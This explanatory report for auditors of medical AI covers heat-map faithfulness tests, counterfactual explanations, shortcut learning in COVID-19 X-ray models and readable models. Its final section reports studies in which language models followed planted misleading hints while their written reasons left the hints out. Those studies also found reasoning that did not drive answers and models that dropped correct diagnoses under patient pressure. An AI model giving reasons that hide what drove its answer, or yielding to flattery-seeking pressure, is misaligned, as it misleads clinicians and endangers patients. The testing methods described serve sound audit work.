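| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Peak within 15 pixels of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.796 | 0.715 | 20% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.883 | 0.835 | 81% |
| Consensus of methods | 0.786 | 0.971 | 85% |
| Random | 0.947 | 0.691 | 3% |

Grad-CAM beat integrated gradients on deletion but did much worse on the other two tests, and on insertion it was hardly better than a random map. A provider that reported only the deletion score would make Grad-CAM look better than the full results do. *From Classification to Clinical Trust* also found that tests disagreed about which method was best, in this case for a brain tumour model. One explanation method put its peak inside the tumour in 80.2% of cases, compared with 6.4% to 21.9% for the others,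 but other methods did better on insertion and on masking the top 10%. The main analysis covered only correct, high-confidence outputs, which an auditor is least likely to be asked about.

Deletion tests probably favour masking methods, because both measure what happens when part of the input is removed. *A comparative study of explainability methods for whole slide classification* (2025) found that every method beat random maps on lymph node slides. Masking methods did significantly better than the rest, perhaps partly because of the test's design.

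Faithfulness can also vary by diagnosis. *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* reports a deletion score of 0.331 for glaucoma and 0.640 for cataract. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve head, a small area, whereas a cataract blurs the whole photograph, so no region stands out. The test used only five images per diagnosis, but it is plausible that heat maps are better suited to findings with a specific location.

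### Repeating with small changes

The auditor can shift the X-ray by a few pixels or brighten it slightly, then compare the score and the map with the originals. If the score stays at 0.81 but the highlighted area moves to the other lung, she should not rely on either map.

The opposite failure, in which a model's output changes but its heat map does not, is harder to notice. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays and ran them through a commercial prototype. Its AUROC fell by 8.6%, but its heat maps did not change, so a radiologist could not have used them to tell that the output was worse. The radiologist would also have had little chance of noticing the alteration, since experts asked to identify the altered X-rays gave correct answers less than 44.8% of the time.

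### Comparing with experts' outlines

A clinician can outline the disease on an image and check whether the heat map falls on it. Researchers measure this match in two ways. The *hit rate* is the share of images in which the map's hottest point lies inside the clinician's outline. *Intersection over union* is the area that the map and the outline share, divided by the total area they cover together.

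*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021; final journal version 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on the test X-rays, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same X-rays to show how well humans agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but in the preprint its hit rate was on average 29.4% below the radiologists'. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 65.9%. The methods did worst on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places.

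The model recognised support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the heat map's hottest point lay on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Grad-CAM's coarse grid is poorly suited to locating a thin tube, so the error may lie in the map rather than the model. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the method or the model caused the poor localisation.

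This limits what an auditor can conclude from an outline. If a model relies on a shortcut, a faithful map should miss the disease. A map can also land on the disease by luck, or because the method highlights anything with strong edges. Outlines test whether the explanation agrees with a clinician, so they should accompany a deletion test and not replace it. If the hospital mainly wants to know where the disease is, *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) recommends a model trained to detect or outline it.

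### Whether a heat map can reveal a wrong output

Developers often test explanations only on correct outputs. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from correctly classified chest X-rays and gave them an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. That score would be useful evidence only if maps for incorrect outputs scored lower.

Chapagai and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, a newer type of network, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested both on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On a set of findings in the Stanford X-rays that radiologists had also located, the hit rate of Grad-CAM heat maps was 57.5% for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists.

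For the main test, they calculated how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest:

E = (share of the heat inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

An E of 1 means that the heat is spread evenly over the whole image. They then calculated the AUROC (0.5 is chance level) for separating correct positive outputs from false ones, first with E and then with the model's own confidence, meaning the distance between its score and the threshold. The results for DenseNet-121 with Grad-CAM were:

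| Site | Concentration on the chest | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Concentration on the chest was almost uninformative at the first two sites and somewhat informative in Hanoi. But adding it to an error detector that the researchers had set up on NIH patients made the detector worse in Hanoi. At the NIH, once they had allowed for confidence, predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, while in Hanoi they were more often right. LIME and SHAP also went from chance or below at the NIH to above chance in Hanoi, so the change was not limited to Grad-CAM. Across both models and all sites, the data ruled out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding the maps to the detector.

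False positives usually had sensible-looking maps because a confident false positive is also based on strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence is in the chest too. Both models had passed the weight randomisation test, so their maps did depend on the learned weights.

The measure is crude, however. It counts heat anywhere in the chest as plausible, but a radiologist would object to heat over the heart when the finding is a collapsed lung. Chapagai and colleagues did not ask radiologists to use the maps, and it would take experiments with clinicians to learn whether explanations help them catch errors. But the study does show that automatically checking whether the heat falls in the right general area is not a useful way to detect errors. The model's confidence was more useful. Keeping only the more confident half of DenseNet-121's positive outputs in Hanoi reduced the share of false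 ones from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it only to 50.3%.

### Images, patient records and waveforms

If the product returns raw scores, masking is the best starting point for images, because it measures the model directly and the hospital can do it alone. Blurred or average-coloured patches are safer masks than black ones. Grad-CAM is a reasonable quick check on a convolutional network but not on a vision transformer. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, its maps for the transformer agreed poorly with those from LIME and SHAP, which agreed fairly well with each other. The auditor should use at least two methods and treat any region that only one of them highlights as unconfirmed.

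Shapley values are the natural choice for patient records because each feature, such as lactate or age, already has a meaning. The main difficulty is that many features are correlated. Haemoglobin and haematocrit both reflect the number of red blood cells, so replacing only one with its baseline value produces a patient who could not exist. The auditor can avoid this by treating such features as one group. She should also check how the model handles missing values, because the credit given to a lactate result may partly reflect the concern that led a doctor to order the test, as researchers suspected with the first Epic model.

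For waveforms such as electrocardiograms (ECGs), gradient × input, a common variant that multiplies each gradient by the signal, tends to highlight the tall spikes of each heartbeat simply because they are tall. Masking whole segments, such as one beat or one electrode's recording, gives results that a cardiologist can interpret. The auditor should replace the masked segment with a typical beat from the same patient, because a flat line looks like a loose electrode or a stopped heart. This method fails for an irregular rhythm, which lies in the spacing between beats, so the auditor has to change the spacing and check whether the score changes.

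## Altered inputs, comparison cases and readable models

An auditor can often learn more than a heat map shows by changing the input and checking whether the output changes, or by comparing the case with similar ones. Much of this work is unnecessary for some models, because anyone can read how they calculate a score.

### The smallest change that alters the output

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* gives counterfactual explanations a fixed form: the model returned this score because certain variables had these values, and if they had had those other values, with everything else constant, it would have returned a different score. Ideally, the change is as small as possible. A program usually looks for an altered input x′ that minimises:

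λ × [S(x′) − t]² + d(x, x′)

S(x′) is the model's score for the altered input, and t is the target score, for example one just below the threshold. The distance d measures how far x′ is from the original input x. The program increases λ until the score is close enough to t. For patient records, a common choice of distance is:

d(x, x′) = Σ_i |x_i − x′_i| / m_i

Here m_i is the typical spread of feature i among patients. Without dividing by m_i, a change of 10 in heart rate would count twice as much as a change of 5 in lactate, although the lactate change is far more serious.

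### A worked example from a patient record

Suppose a simple sepsis model calculates a patient's risk as 1 / (1 + e^−z), where:

z = −7 + 0.6 × lactate + 0.03 × heart rate + 0.02 × age

A 70-year-old man has a lactate of 3.0 mmol/L and a heart rate of 110. His z is −0.5 and his risk is 0.38, so he triggers the hospital's alert, which has a threshold of 0.30. Three changes would each have prevented it:

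| Change | New risk | Typical spread | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate from 110 to 98 | 0.297 | 12 | 1.0 |
| Lactate from 3.0 to 2.4 | 0.297 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Age from 70 to 52 | 0.297 | 12 | 1.5 |

The program would report the heart rate because that change has the smallest distance. But if the hospital had measured the spread of lactate in intensive care, where it might be 1.0, the distance for lactate would be 0.6 and the program would report lactate instead, even though the model and the patient were the same. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* recommends giving people several counterfactuals, since the closest one is not always the most informative.

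The doctor learns that a difference of 12 beats per minute decided the alert. If a nurse took the man's pulse just after he walked back from the bathroom, she should take it again. If his heart has beaten this fast for years because of a rhythm disorder, the doctor has reason to doubt that the model's usual pattern applies to him.

She cannot learn from the counterfactual whether he has sepsis, or whether the lactate result came from another patient's blood. It is also not a reason to slow his heart. A beta-blocker could lower his heart rate to 98 and stop the alert, but it would leave any infection untreated. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* says that clinical counterfactuals must be physiologically plausible and preserve legitimate correlations between features. This search does not reliably meet either requirement. One of its counterfactuals makes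 the man 18 years younger, and another lowers his heart rate but not his lactate, although both would normally fall as he recovered.

### How generative models alter images

The same search works badly on images, because the smallest change that alters the output is often a faint pattern of noise that no doctor could see or interpret. Developers therefore use generative models, which learn to produce realistic images. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator produces images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) used this approach to explain medical classifiers to people without medical training. Many newer systems use diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in small steps, and the classifier can guide those steps towards the desired output.

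An altered image can mislead in two main ways. First, the generator may change several features at once. If it lightens a mole and also removes the hair around it, a dermatologist cannot tell which change lowered the score. Second, the image may reflect what the generator learned rather than what the classifier uses. For example, if many pneumonia patients in the generator's training data had heart monitor wires, the generator may add a wire whenever it adds pneumonia, even if the classifier ignores wires. An auditor can check for both problems by undoing one change at a time and scoring the image again.

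### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray models

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee investigated what such models had learned.

The researchers trained networks in the same way as the earlier groups. Their 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and their negative ones came from the US National Institutes of Health. A network could therefore do well just by recognising which collection an X-ray came from. They built a second dataset from the Valencia region of Spain. Its negative X-rays came from one hospital and its positive ones from several hospitals in the same regional system.

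The networks did well on new X-rays from the sources they had learned from, but lost half their performance on the Spanish dataset. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did poorly on the other dataset. Simpler networks showed the same gap. DeGrave and colleagues also considered whether the gap arose because the Spanish patients with positive tests had fewer visible signs of disease, but it remained when they counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

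The researchers first used heat maps, which often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, and sometimes the corners of the film or the diaphragm. They then trained GANs to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The GANs changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a sign of the disease, but they also changed the letters and the edges of the film. They had learned the differences between the collections rather than how the classifiers worked. The classifiers reliably changed their output for the altered X-rays, but the researchers could not tell from this which of the changes was responsible.

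Direct edits to the X-rays showed how much particular features affected the model's predictions. When the researchers swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative one and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. They also swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times, and at most a handful of those swaps had as large an effect. In another negative X-ray, the researchers moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to be in positive X-rays, and the predicted odds rose about 700-fold.

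The study also showed that a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut. The patients' position differed between positive and negative X-rays in both datasets, so a network that relied on it would have done well on both. DeGrave and colleagues inferred from the size of the gap that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of disease, but they did not measure each shortcut's contribution.

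They argued that explanation methods should be a prerequisite for clinical use, while Ghassemi and colleagues took the opposite position a year later. The study supports the narrower claim that heat maps and GANs can suggest what to test. The proof came from edited X-rays, which a hospital can make with ordinary image software.

Other researchers have since automated part of the search. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. These networks could predict the diagnosis from sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This approach can only find shortcuts that somebody has thought to look for.

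### How dermatologists audited skin-lesion classifiers

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues asked dermatologists to interpret altered images. A journal published the study in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. The study covered five classifiers for telling melanomas from harmless lookalikes: two smartphone apps, an academic model whose later version was approved for use in Europe, and reproductions of a famous academic model and a competition winner. Other developers declined to share their models.

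The researchers trained a separate generator for each classifier on each of two image collections, one of ordinary photographs and one of close-ups taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. Each generator had to produce images that looked real, received the desired score from the classifier, and could be turned back into the original. An earlier version of the technique could also make changes that had no effect on the classifier, so the researchers modified the training to discourage this.

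For each original image, the generator made one version that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Comparing these two was safer than comparing either with the original, because any flaw the generator added to every image would appear in both.

Two dermatologists rejected images with visible flaws, which left 92 photographs and 100 close-ups. They then worked independently, without knowing which classifier a pair belonged to or which version that classifier had labelled malignant. For each pair, they said which lesion looked more like melanoma and described the differences. They used their own words for the first 100 pairs. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs, and the dermatologists could add to it.

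The most common difference was the darkness of the lesion. Darker lesions usually got higher scores, which matches how dermatologists judge them. The exception was the academic model with a European successor when it scored close-ups, a type of image that was not in its training data. The classifiers also responded to features of the surrounding skin that have little or no established role in diagnosis, including hair, skin grooves and a pink tint.

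In photographs, darker surrounding skin was consistently associated with a malignant output, most often for the competition model, which was trained only on images of light skin. The altered images could not show whether the model reacted to skin tone or to lighting, because the generator may not have separated the two. Either would be a problem for dark-skinned patients, since camera designers have often tuned colours for light skin.

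DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of the pink tint directly by using software to change only the colour of 20,260 close-ups. DeepDerm, the reproduction of the academic model, gave pinker images lower scores, and Scanoma, one of the apps, gave them higher scores, as the dermatologists' labels had suggested. The largest change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score, enough to turn a 0.60 into a negative result at a threshold of 0.50.

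The evidence for most other features is weaker, because no reliable tool could change them one at a time. The number of pairs in which a feature differed also doesn't measure how strongly it affects a score. The dermatologists could do what the software could not, which was to put the changes into medical terms and identify which were relevant to melanoma. They also recognised that one false positive was a reasonable mistake, because they would have biopsied that lesion themselves.

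An auditor who wants to repeat this needs the model itself and a lot of time. Each generator took between a week and a month to train. The dermatologists needed about half an hour for 20 pairs, so reviewing 192 images for each of five classifiers would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

### Causal counterfactuals and tests with clinicians

Newer methods try to avoid unrelated changes. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, adapt an existing image generator to follow a causal model, an explicit account of which features affect which others. If the generator makes a patient older, the effects of age should change too, but a pacemaker should stay the same. They report that their images could reveal a shortcut in a chest X-ray classifier and help reduce it. The images can only be as good as the causal model,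 so an auditor should ask who specified it and on what evidence.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, do without a generator. Their method alters an image that the classifier calls healthy, such as a brain scan, in four steps:

1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier says shows a tumour.
2. Mask parts of that scan to find a minimal set of pixels that is enough to produce the tumour output.
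3. Choose a small area of the healthy scan and move its pixel values gradually towards the values of those pixels.
4. Stop when the output changes, or try a larger area if it does not.

The altered image may look nothing like a real tumour. This can be useful in an audit, because if a small grey smudge makes the classifier report a tumour, the auditor has found a weakness. Under a strict limit on how much an image could change, the method succeeded for 85% of 560 brain images and 67% of 277 skin images. The GAN from *GANterfactual* changed the output for most of the brain images, but its altered images all looked much alike, so they revealed little about individual scans. Kelly and colleagues ran the competing methods with default settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the difference.

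Clinicians have mostly judged whether altered images look real. For *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated 70 altered and 30 real mammograms without knowing which were which, and often gave both kinds middling scores for realism. In *Causal Disentanglement for Robust Long-tail Medical Image Generation* (2025), ten radiologists assessed 100 pairs of original and generated images and, on average, found the intended disease in 86% of the generated ones. Ophthalmologists could hardly tell the retinal images in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* from real ones.

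A generator could pass all of these tests even if its images did not depend on the classifier it is supposed to explain. A more relevant test would give doctors a classifier with a known fault and measure whether altered images help them find the fault. Kelly and colleagues leave testing whether clinicians find their images useful for auditing to future work.

### Errors that counterfactuals miss

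Huang and Grote examine how well counterfactuals reveal different kinds of error. Counterfactuals work best when a decision depended on something that should not have counted, such as race. They are less useful when the model's pattern does not fit the person, as in Yaojun's case, because he needs medical knowledge to see the problem. They are least useful when the data or the calculation is wrong.

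In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank's automated system refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The bank's record may be out of date, or its formula may be wrong. If the bank tells her that it would have approved a ratio below 40%, and she knows that hers is 30%, she has found the error. But the bank might instead tell her, truthfully, that larger savings would have been enough, which would not reveal the error. Their remedy is to show her the data and ask whether they are correct. The same remedy applies if a hospital scores the wrong patient's X-ray, because any counterfactual would also be about the wrong patient.

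Many counterfactuals can also be true at once. A woman who is not white might still have been rejected if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but accepted if she had been a white man. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test every combination of the suspect features, which takes 7 tests for three features and 1,023 for ten.

Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people query the model several times with cases of their own. They discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder who was rejected after personality tests. He could have asked whether a better test result would have got him an interview, instead of learning only that a PhD would have. A case worker with legal, statistical and subject knowledge would help people choose their questions. The number of queries would have to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer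 private information. But a limit also makes people more likely to miss the evidence they need. Huang and Grote leave open what trade-off is acceptable.

The proposal suits decisions based on forms and patient records. A patient cannot easily alter an X-ray, so for images an expert would have to prepare the queries, for example by removing a letter from the film. The hospital would also have to run the queries on the model version that produced the disputed output. If the query form already contained the recorded data, Aisha might notice the wrong ratio before she submitted a query.

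### Concepts and similar cases

*Concept-based explanations* measure the influence of something that doctors have a name for, such as an enlarged heart. In the best-known method, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, the auditor collects images with and without the concept and records the network's internal values h for each. A simple classifier then finds the direction v in which the two groups differ. The sensitivity of a patient's score to the concept is:

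C = ∇S(h) · v

A positive C means that slightly more of the concept would raise the score. An auditor can use this to test for a suspected shortcut, such as a surgeon's pen marks. But if all the examples with enlarged hearts came from one scanner, v may represent the scanner.

*Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) uses such directions to produce chest X-rays that show more or less of a finding. The method worked well for enlarged hearts but had difficulty with atelectasis (the collapse of part of a lung), which is usually a smaller feature on the X-ray.

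Other methods present comparison cases. *MiMICRI*, a 2024 study of heart images, describes methods that show a similar case from the training data and methods that show *prototypes*, which are typical image patches that resemble parts of the patient's image. For the disputed X-ray with a score of 0.81, the hospital could retrieve the ten most similar films from its own archive and look up the patients' CT results. If seven of those patients had old scars and no pneumonia, the radiologist would have a good reason to order a CT.

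Retrieval usually relies on the network's own measure of similarity, so it can repeat the network's mistakes. One of the COVID-19 networks might have retrieved X-rays with the same style of lettering. The auditor should check what else the retrieved cases have in common, and should decide how many to retrieve before seeing any.

### Models that people can read

A *scoring system* adds up a few whole numbers. The 2HELPS2B score, which Struck and colleagues published in 2017, estimates the risk that a hospital patient will have a seizure. It gives one point for a past seizure, one point for each of four findings on a recording of brain activity, and two points for a fifth finding. A score of 0 means a risk of about 5%, a score of 2 about 27% and a score of 4 about 73%. A doctor who doubts the result can recount the points in a minute.

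An *additive model* is more flexible:

z = c + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + … + f_n(x_n)

Each f_i is a curve that shows how one feature changes the score, and c is a constant. The sepsis model in the worked example is an additive model whose curves are straight lines. The curves are the model itself, so nobody has to estimate each feature's contribution afterwards.

Caruana and colleagues built a readable model to predict deaths from pneumonia (*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). It predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. These patients had died less often in the training data because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. The developers could see the asthma term and remove it, whereas a neural network could have learned the same pattern without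 anyone noticing.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who worked on 2HELPS2B, makes the general case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, so users have to doubt both the model and its explanation. With a readable model, they can check the calculation and spot a mistyped input. She also denies that readable models are generally less accurate when the features are meaningful. Her reason is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and a large set of such models probably includes a simple one. She accepts that finding it can take more work and expertise.

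The evidence for patient records mostly supports her. Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that people can read if it uses few features. On average, machine learning did no better in the comparisons with a low risk of bias. But many of the datasets were small, so the review does not rule out an advantage with millions of records. In Caruana and colleagues' study, an additive model that also included pairs of features had an AUROC of about 0.86, slightly higher than an opaque model's. A hospital buying a sepsis alert can reasonably ask the supplier to show that the alert outperforms a simple score on the hospital's own patients.

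Rudin's argument is harder to apply to images, because a single pixel has no medical meaning. One compromise is a network that first scores named findings and then calculates the diagnosis from those scores alone. A doctor can correct a finding that the network got wrong and see the diagnosis change. Koh and colleagues tested this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and found it about as accurate as an ordinary network at grading arthritis on knee X-rays, but somewhat less accurate at identifying birds. The design needs training images on which experts have labelled every finding, and the part that recognises the findings is still a network that nobody can read.

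## Written reasons from language models

Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can give reasons for a diagnosis in ordinary words, so a clinician can follow them without knowing how the network works. But the same network produces the diagnosis and the reasons, and an auditor has to check whether the reasons describe what determined the diagnosis.

### How a model produces reasons

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token:

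P(w_t | question, w_1, …, w_{t−1})

Here w_t is the token at position t. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. The reasons could have influenced the diagnosis only if they came before it in the text.

Suppose a doctor gives a language model the record of a 70-year-old man with a fever, a fast heartbeat and a lactate of 3.0, and the model answers "sepsis". If the model wrote its reasons before the answer, they are called a *chain of thought*. Both the reasons and the record were then input to the calculation that produced "sepsis", so the model might have given the same answer from the record alone.

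If a doctor asks a language model to explain a diagnosis it has already given, the reasons it writes cannot have influenced that diagnosis. The model produces text that plausibly follows the diagnosis, such as "sepsis", and it can do this equally well when the diagnosis is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence Clinical Reasoning in Board-Style Clinical Vignettes* tested four chatbots on ten cases, and several gave persuasive explanations for wrong diagnoses.

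Citations usually come from a search program, which finds relevant documents or passages from the patient's record and adds them to the model's input. Without a search, the model produces references from what it learned in training, and some of those references do not exist.

The doctor may not see the original chain of thought. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026), many products hide it, show a summary written by a smaller model, or display only labels such as "analysing". An auditor should find out which of these the doctor saw. Lack and colleagues would discourage asking models to give users reasons, although they accept that a chain of thought can make answers more accurate. That seems too strict for an audit, because even an unfaithful reason can contain a checkable claim.

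### Planting a misleading hint

To test whether a model's explanation is faithful, an auditor can add a misleading cue to a case and see whether the answer changes. If it does, a faithful explanation should mention the cue. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), they could steer models' answers with cues that the explanations never mentioned.

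In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) took 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and added a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B".

| Model | Chose the hinted wrong answer | Fall in accuracy | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
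| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

The models' use of the hint is unsurprising, because the hint was blunt and developers train these models to follow instructions. Most of their explanations did not mention the hint, which is more serious for an audit because a doctor reading them would see only medical reasons for a wrong answer. Claude's explanations were more open about the hint, but Claude still chose the hinted answer about as often as the other models.

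Some researchers dispute what this test measures. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites one work arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and another arguing that the measured rate depends on how researchers classify the explanations. Afolabi and colleagues used a program that searched for certain wording, which could miss a subtle acknowledgement of the hint. An auditor with a few dozen cases should read the explanations herself.

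In practice, the hint might be a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested five models on 200 dental radiology cases. ChatGPT's accuracy was 57.5% without a hint, 43.5% with a misleading hint and 28.5% with a misleading hint presented as authoritative. Gemini, Grok and Claude also did worse with the misleading hint, and worse still when it seemed authoritative. A hospital can run a similar test by comparing a model's accuracy on the same records with and without the referring doctor's opinion.

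Other cues have much less effect. Afolabi and colleagues gave the models three examples in which the right answer was always option B, but this hardly affected the models' answers to the next question. An auditor therefore has to test the cues that occur in her own hospital's records.

### Changing a clinical fact

Another test changes a medical fact and compares both the reasons and the answer with the originals. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, applied it to 14 models, using 200 questions from each of four medical question sets. They changed the patient's age or sex, reversed a finding ("reports fever" became "does not report fever"), or swapped words such as "mild" and "severe". For the 11 models whose reasoning they could analyse, the results were as follows (the first and last percentages are calculated from the published figures):

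| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

In one example, researchers changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about chronic mountain sickness. The model's reasoning still discussed the acute form, and the model gave the same drug as its answer.

Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. The models' reasoning rarely mentioned the new fact, which is better evidence against them than an unchanged answer. A model could have taken the fact into account without repeating it, but when Xu and colleagues had another language model judge the reasoning by its meaning, the 72.9% figure rose to 74.3%.

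The 16.6% should worry an auditor most, because the answer changed and the reasoning did not show why. The clinicians reviewed 75 of the changed answers and agreed that 10 were harmful. In one case, a patient with signs of sepsis was reclassified as non-urgent after a change in demographic details.

Most of the models were small (7 to 14 billion parameters), and Xu and colleagues did not store the reasoning of the three commercial ones. The percentages may therefore be quite different for the larger models that hospitals are likely to buy now.

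An auditor can also ask the model which change to the findings would have changed its diagnosis, then make that change and run the case again. If the model names a normal lactate but still answers "sepsis" when the lactate is normal, its prediction about its own behaviour was wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats predicting such changes as a separate ability from explaining the present answer, so a model that passes one test could fail the other.

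Before editing a case to test the model, the auditor should run the original about ten times. Most chatbots pick tokens partly at random, so the answer can change even when the input doesn't. If 3 of 10 identical runs give a different diagnosis, a single changed answer after an edit doesn't show that the edit mattered.

### Removing the evidence or the reasoning

Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the evidence a model quoted had affected its answer. They made each model support every step of its reasoning with an exact quotation from the question, then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and ran the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

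Removing one passage may not change the answer if another passage is enough to produce it, as can also happen when masking parts of an image. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on the influence of the reasoning.

They also report that removals turned wrong answers right at a higher rate than right answers wrong, and they take this as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. But ChatGPT had answered 92 of the 100 questions correctly, so its correction rate is based on only eight questions. Overall, removals lowered the three models' accuracy by 1 to 5 points. This result adds little to the 10% figure.

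Xu and colleagues cut a model's chain of thought in half, deleted a step, replaced a decisive word, added filler or changed the order, then let the model continue from the altered text. Average accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 points for 11 of the 14 models. Nine of the models also did about as well, at the median, when asked to answer without reasoning.

The models could still see the question while they continued, so they could have ignored the damaged text and solved it again. This supports Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning was mostly "decorative", meaning it did not drive the answer. The researchers distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what did drive the answer. A decorative explanation might still help a reader spot an error. All the questions in the study were multiple-choice, and the reasoning could matter more in open-ended cases that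 are too hard for the model to answer directly.

A hospital should not replace these tests with easier measurements. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) also removes text to see whether the answer changes, and it argues that accuracy, consistency and agreement between models are all misleading signs of faithfulness. For example, three models can agree because they all react to the same phrase in a referral letter.

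### Asking "Are you sure?"

*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Samsel and colleagues in which ten language models diagnosed written cases and were then asked whether they were sure. The models received no new clinical information, but their overall accuracy fell because they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

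Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and the question makes it change 10% of its answers regardless of whether they are right. It loses 8 correct answers and gains at most 2, so its accuracy falls. The question helps only if the model is much more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one.

Some models correct their mistakes on exam questions when asked whether they are sure. In *Performance of 5 AI Models on United States Medical Licensing Examination*, researchers asked five models "Are you sure?" twice after each of 119 questions. Copilot's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.9%, a gain of six answers, and most changes by the other models were also corrections. Grok never changed an answer, so it corrected none of its mistakes.

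The results differ, but neither study shows that a doctor can verify a diagnosis by asking the question. A colleague may remember how the patient looked or examine him again. A chatbot that cannot look anything up has only the same text as before, plus a sentence expressing doubt. A repeated answer is therefore not a second opinion, and a changed one tells the doctor that the answer was unstable, but not which of the two is right.

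She can get more from the chatbot by adding evidence, such as a new laboratory result, or by asking which passage of the record supports a claim and reading that passage. She can also start a new conversation with the same record, leaving out the first answer and her own view. If the two answers differ, both need confirmation from outside the model.

A patient's own opinion can matter even more than her question. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) simulated emergency consultations and found that each tactic patients used to persuade a model succeeded about a third of the time. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 cases. Conversation with a neutral patient hardly affected the models' accuracy, but accuracy fell markedly when the patient held biased beliefs. In an example from *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a patient named a disease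 that the researchers had invented, and within one turn the model adopted it in place of its correct diagnosis.

How much a user's pressure changes a model's answer depends on the model and the task. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) put ten models under increasing pressure in medical conversations and found that Gemini models resisted it best. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Furtmann and Gerard asked models to review extracts from the methods of clinical studies, and a user who sounded confident or senior did not make them approve flawed extracts. An auditor investigating a chatbot's advice needs the whole conversation, because an earlier remark by the doctor may have led to the disputed answer.

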